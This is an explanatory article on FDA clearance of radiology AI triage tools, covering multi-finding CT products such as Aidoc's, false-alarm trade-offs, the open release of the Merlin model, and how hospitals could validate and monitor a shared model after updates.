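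A false alarm does less harm in triage because a radiologist still reads every scan. It mostly means that one patient's scan gets read early and others wait a little longer. But triage only works if the software flags a minority of scans, because flagging nearly all of them hardly changes the order.

### Clearance for a stated purpose

The FDA clears a device for an intended use, such as flagging suspected appendicitis on adults' CT scans so that a radiologist can read them sooner. Radiology AI usually goes through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

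The evidence needed depends on what the software does. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA says software that detects lesions must be tested differently from software that scores a lesion the doctor has already picked out.

In April 2026, the FDA rejected a petition from the Australian company Harrison.ai that would have let companies with an existing clearance skip the review of some new products. The agency explained that each new finding may need different expertise, different test scans and a different way of establishing the right answer. Over several years, it had put every application under one product code on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results, even though many of the companies already had a similar device on the market. 康 (2026), in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*, reports that the final order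 keeping the review took effect in September.

This system suits single-task tools because a developer needs only one set of test scans and one existing device for comparison. A general model may save work in training, but its developer still has to provide evidence for each claimed use. Merlin's 752 tasks would not count as evidence in an application for approval to flag appendicitis.

The number of authorized devices keeps growing. RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI* counts 1,104 radiology devices among the 1,451 on the FDA's list through December 2025. The vendor IntuitionLabs reports that the list had grown to 1,614 devices by 4 September 2026. If radiology's share stayed at 76%, about 1,230 of those would be radiology devices. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete.

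### Products that flag many findings

Several of the newer CT products cover a group of findings:

| Product | FDA clearance | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc CARE Multi-triage CT Body | January 2026 | 11: diverticulitis, abscess, appendicitis, damaged bowel from poor blood flow or gas in its wall, obstructing kidney stone, small and large bowel obstruction, injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney, pelvic fracture |
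| A second Aidoc CARE product | Early 2026 | 4: collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, shoulder fracture or dislocation |
| a2z-Unified-Triage | Before September 2026 | 7: inflamed gallbladder, pancreatitis, aortic aneurysm, diverticulitis, free air, swollen kidney from blocked urine, small bowel obstruction |
| a2z-Abdo-Triage | September 2026 | 10, including appendicitis, abscess, large-volume ascites, obstructing ureteral stone and injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney |

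The a2z findings come from Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026). All four products are for triage, and a radiologist still has to read the full scan. Aidoc fine-tuned both of its products from a foundation model. (Hall's figure of 14 indications for Aidoc's abdominal software includes the 11 in its January clearance.)

The FDA (2026) published Aidoc's summary of the evidence for the 11-finding product. Aidoc tested the product on 1,769 past scans from six US sites, with 280 scans for each finding, about half of them positive. Three senior radiologists supplied the correct answers. The AUROC was between 0.974 and 1.00 for every finding. This is well above Merlin's zero-shot results, but Aidoc had trained its model on labelled examples and used different test scans.

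Aidoc offers several alarm settings, of which the table shows the default and the two extremes. Each false-alarm figure is the sum of the error rates for all 11 findings, and the last column assumes that 1% of patients have appendicitis.

| Setting | Average sensitivity | False alarms per 100 scans with none of the findings | Share of appendicitis alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 79 | 8% |
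| Default | 97.1% | 27 | 31% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 4 | 100% |

So even a very accurate product can produce one false alarm for every four scans at its default setting. The 100% in the last row is also uncertain. The product raised no false appendicitis alarms on 139 negative scans, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 2.6%. At that rate, only 27% of its alarms would be right.

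Aidoc's study didn't show that patients got faster care. The FDA's rule for triage software, reproduced in Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*, requires evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter time to review. Aidoc found that its alert took an average of 45 seconds to arrive and compared that with 10.7 seconds for its earlier single-finding product. It didn't measure how much sooner radiologists opened the scans.

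Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, has nevertheless begun to pay extra for the product. AuntMinnie reports that hospitals can claim an add-on payment for eligible inpatients for three years from 1 October 2026.

Report writing is at an earlier stage. Harrison.ai announced in November that its drafting software had received an FDA designation meant to speed up development and review (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft*, 2026). The designation does not allow the company to sell the software. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for public comments on how to assess and monitor generative AI devices.

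### Where Merlin could start

According to NIH, the Merlin team hopes to use earlier clearances as precedents to get approval for simpler tasks first, and to refine report writing later. This fits the 510(k) process, since the developer of a Merlin-based triage tool could name an existing triage product as the comparison.

Triage tools are most useful for findings that need attention within minutes, such as appendicitis and free air, but these are among the findings Merlin recognizes least well. It does well on an enlarged spleen or a missing gallbladder, which are rarely as urgent. Aidoc's performance goal was an AUROC above 0.95 for each finding, so Merlin would probably need much more training to compete.

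### What the team released

The team released Merlin's weights and code, along with 25,494 Stanford scans and their reports. It first checked the scans and reports by hand for personal health information. Anyone can install the software with one command, but access to the scans requires a separate procedure.

A hospital would have to check the license terms for each part, because permission for research use may not cover patient care. The report generator also comes under Meta's Llama 2 license, because it uses RadLlama-7B, which is based on Llama 2. These licenses do not replace FDA clearance.

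### Labels and computing for one hospital

The Merlin team encourages hospitals to fine-tune the model on their own data. The computing is fairly cheap, since one graphics card is enough, but labels may cost more. Recognizing findings from phrases needs no labels for training, while five-year prediction needs patients with years of follow-up. Labels for outlining take at least half an hour per scan, by Qamar's estimate. At that rate, labeling the 29 scans in the team's small test would take about 15 hours, and the 293 in its full test almost 150.

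Testing can require more labels than training. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients with the finding, about as many as Aidoc used. If 1% of patients have it, the hospital would have to search about 14,000 scans. It can use the same scans to test several findings, but it needs enough positive cases of each. It also needs separate scans for choosing the threshold, because testing a threshold on the scans used to choose it makes the result look too good.

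### When one update affects every task

Separate tools usually fail independently. If a hospital updates its appendicitis detector and the new version is worse, its fracture detector still works as before. With a shared encoder, an update changes the embeddings behind every task, so every classifier and threshold has to be tested again. For example, training Merlin for liver cancer in Taiwan also changed how often it reported spinal fractures. A change in the scans can also affect many tasks at once, as probably happened with the thick slices at Merlin's first outside site.

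Regulation limits how freely a company can update a cleared product. Aidoc's algorithm is locked, meaning it doesn't keep learning in use. A company can ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, but *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*, an entry in a database of clearances, shows that Aidoc's 11-finding product has no such plan. In June 2026, the FDA (2026) created a class for radiology software that takes measurements and includes a change control plan, so the approach is available for at least some imaging tools. 康 notes that hospitals also need controls to make sure they are using the version the FDA cleared.

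Hospitals can't rely on radiologists to notice every error. As Carey reports, the FDA pointed out that nobody may know a patient's true condition until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

Some problems quickly change the number of scans the model flags. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 abdominal scans a week and the model normally flags 50 for appendicitis. A jump to 80 would stand out within a week. A loss of sensitivity is much harder to detect. If 10 patients a week have appendicitis and sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, the model misses two cases a week instead of one. By a standard calculation, the hospital would need about 70 confirmed cases, or seven weeks of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It would also have to look for appendicitis among the patients the model didn't flag.

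If a hospital monitors 30 findings and each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false warning, it will get an average of 1.5 false warnings a week. With a shared model, a fault in the encoder or in the preparation of scans is likely to disturb several findings at once. This makes the fault easier to recognize, because a sudden change in ten alarm rates is more noticeable than a change in one.

Before switching off its existing tools, a hospital could run the new model on the same scans without showing doctors the results, and compare it with those tools on each finding. An average would not be enough, because the model could do better on nine findings and still miss more cases of appendicitis than the current tool. The hospital should also keep the model's previous version ready to restore after an update, because a fault in a shared model could disable every alarm at once.
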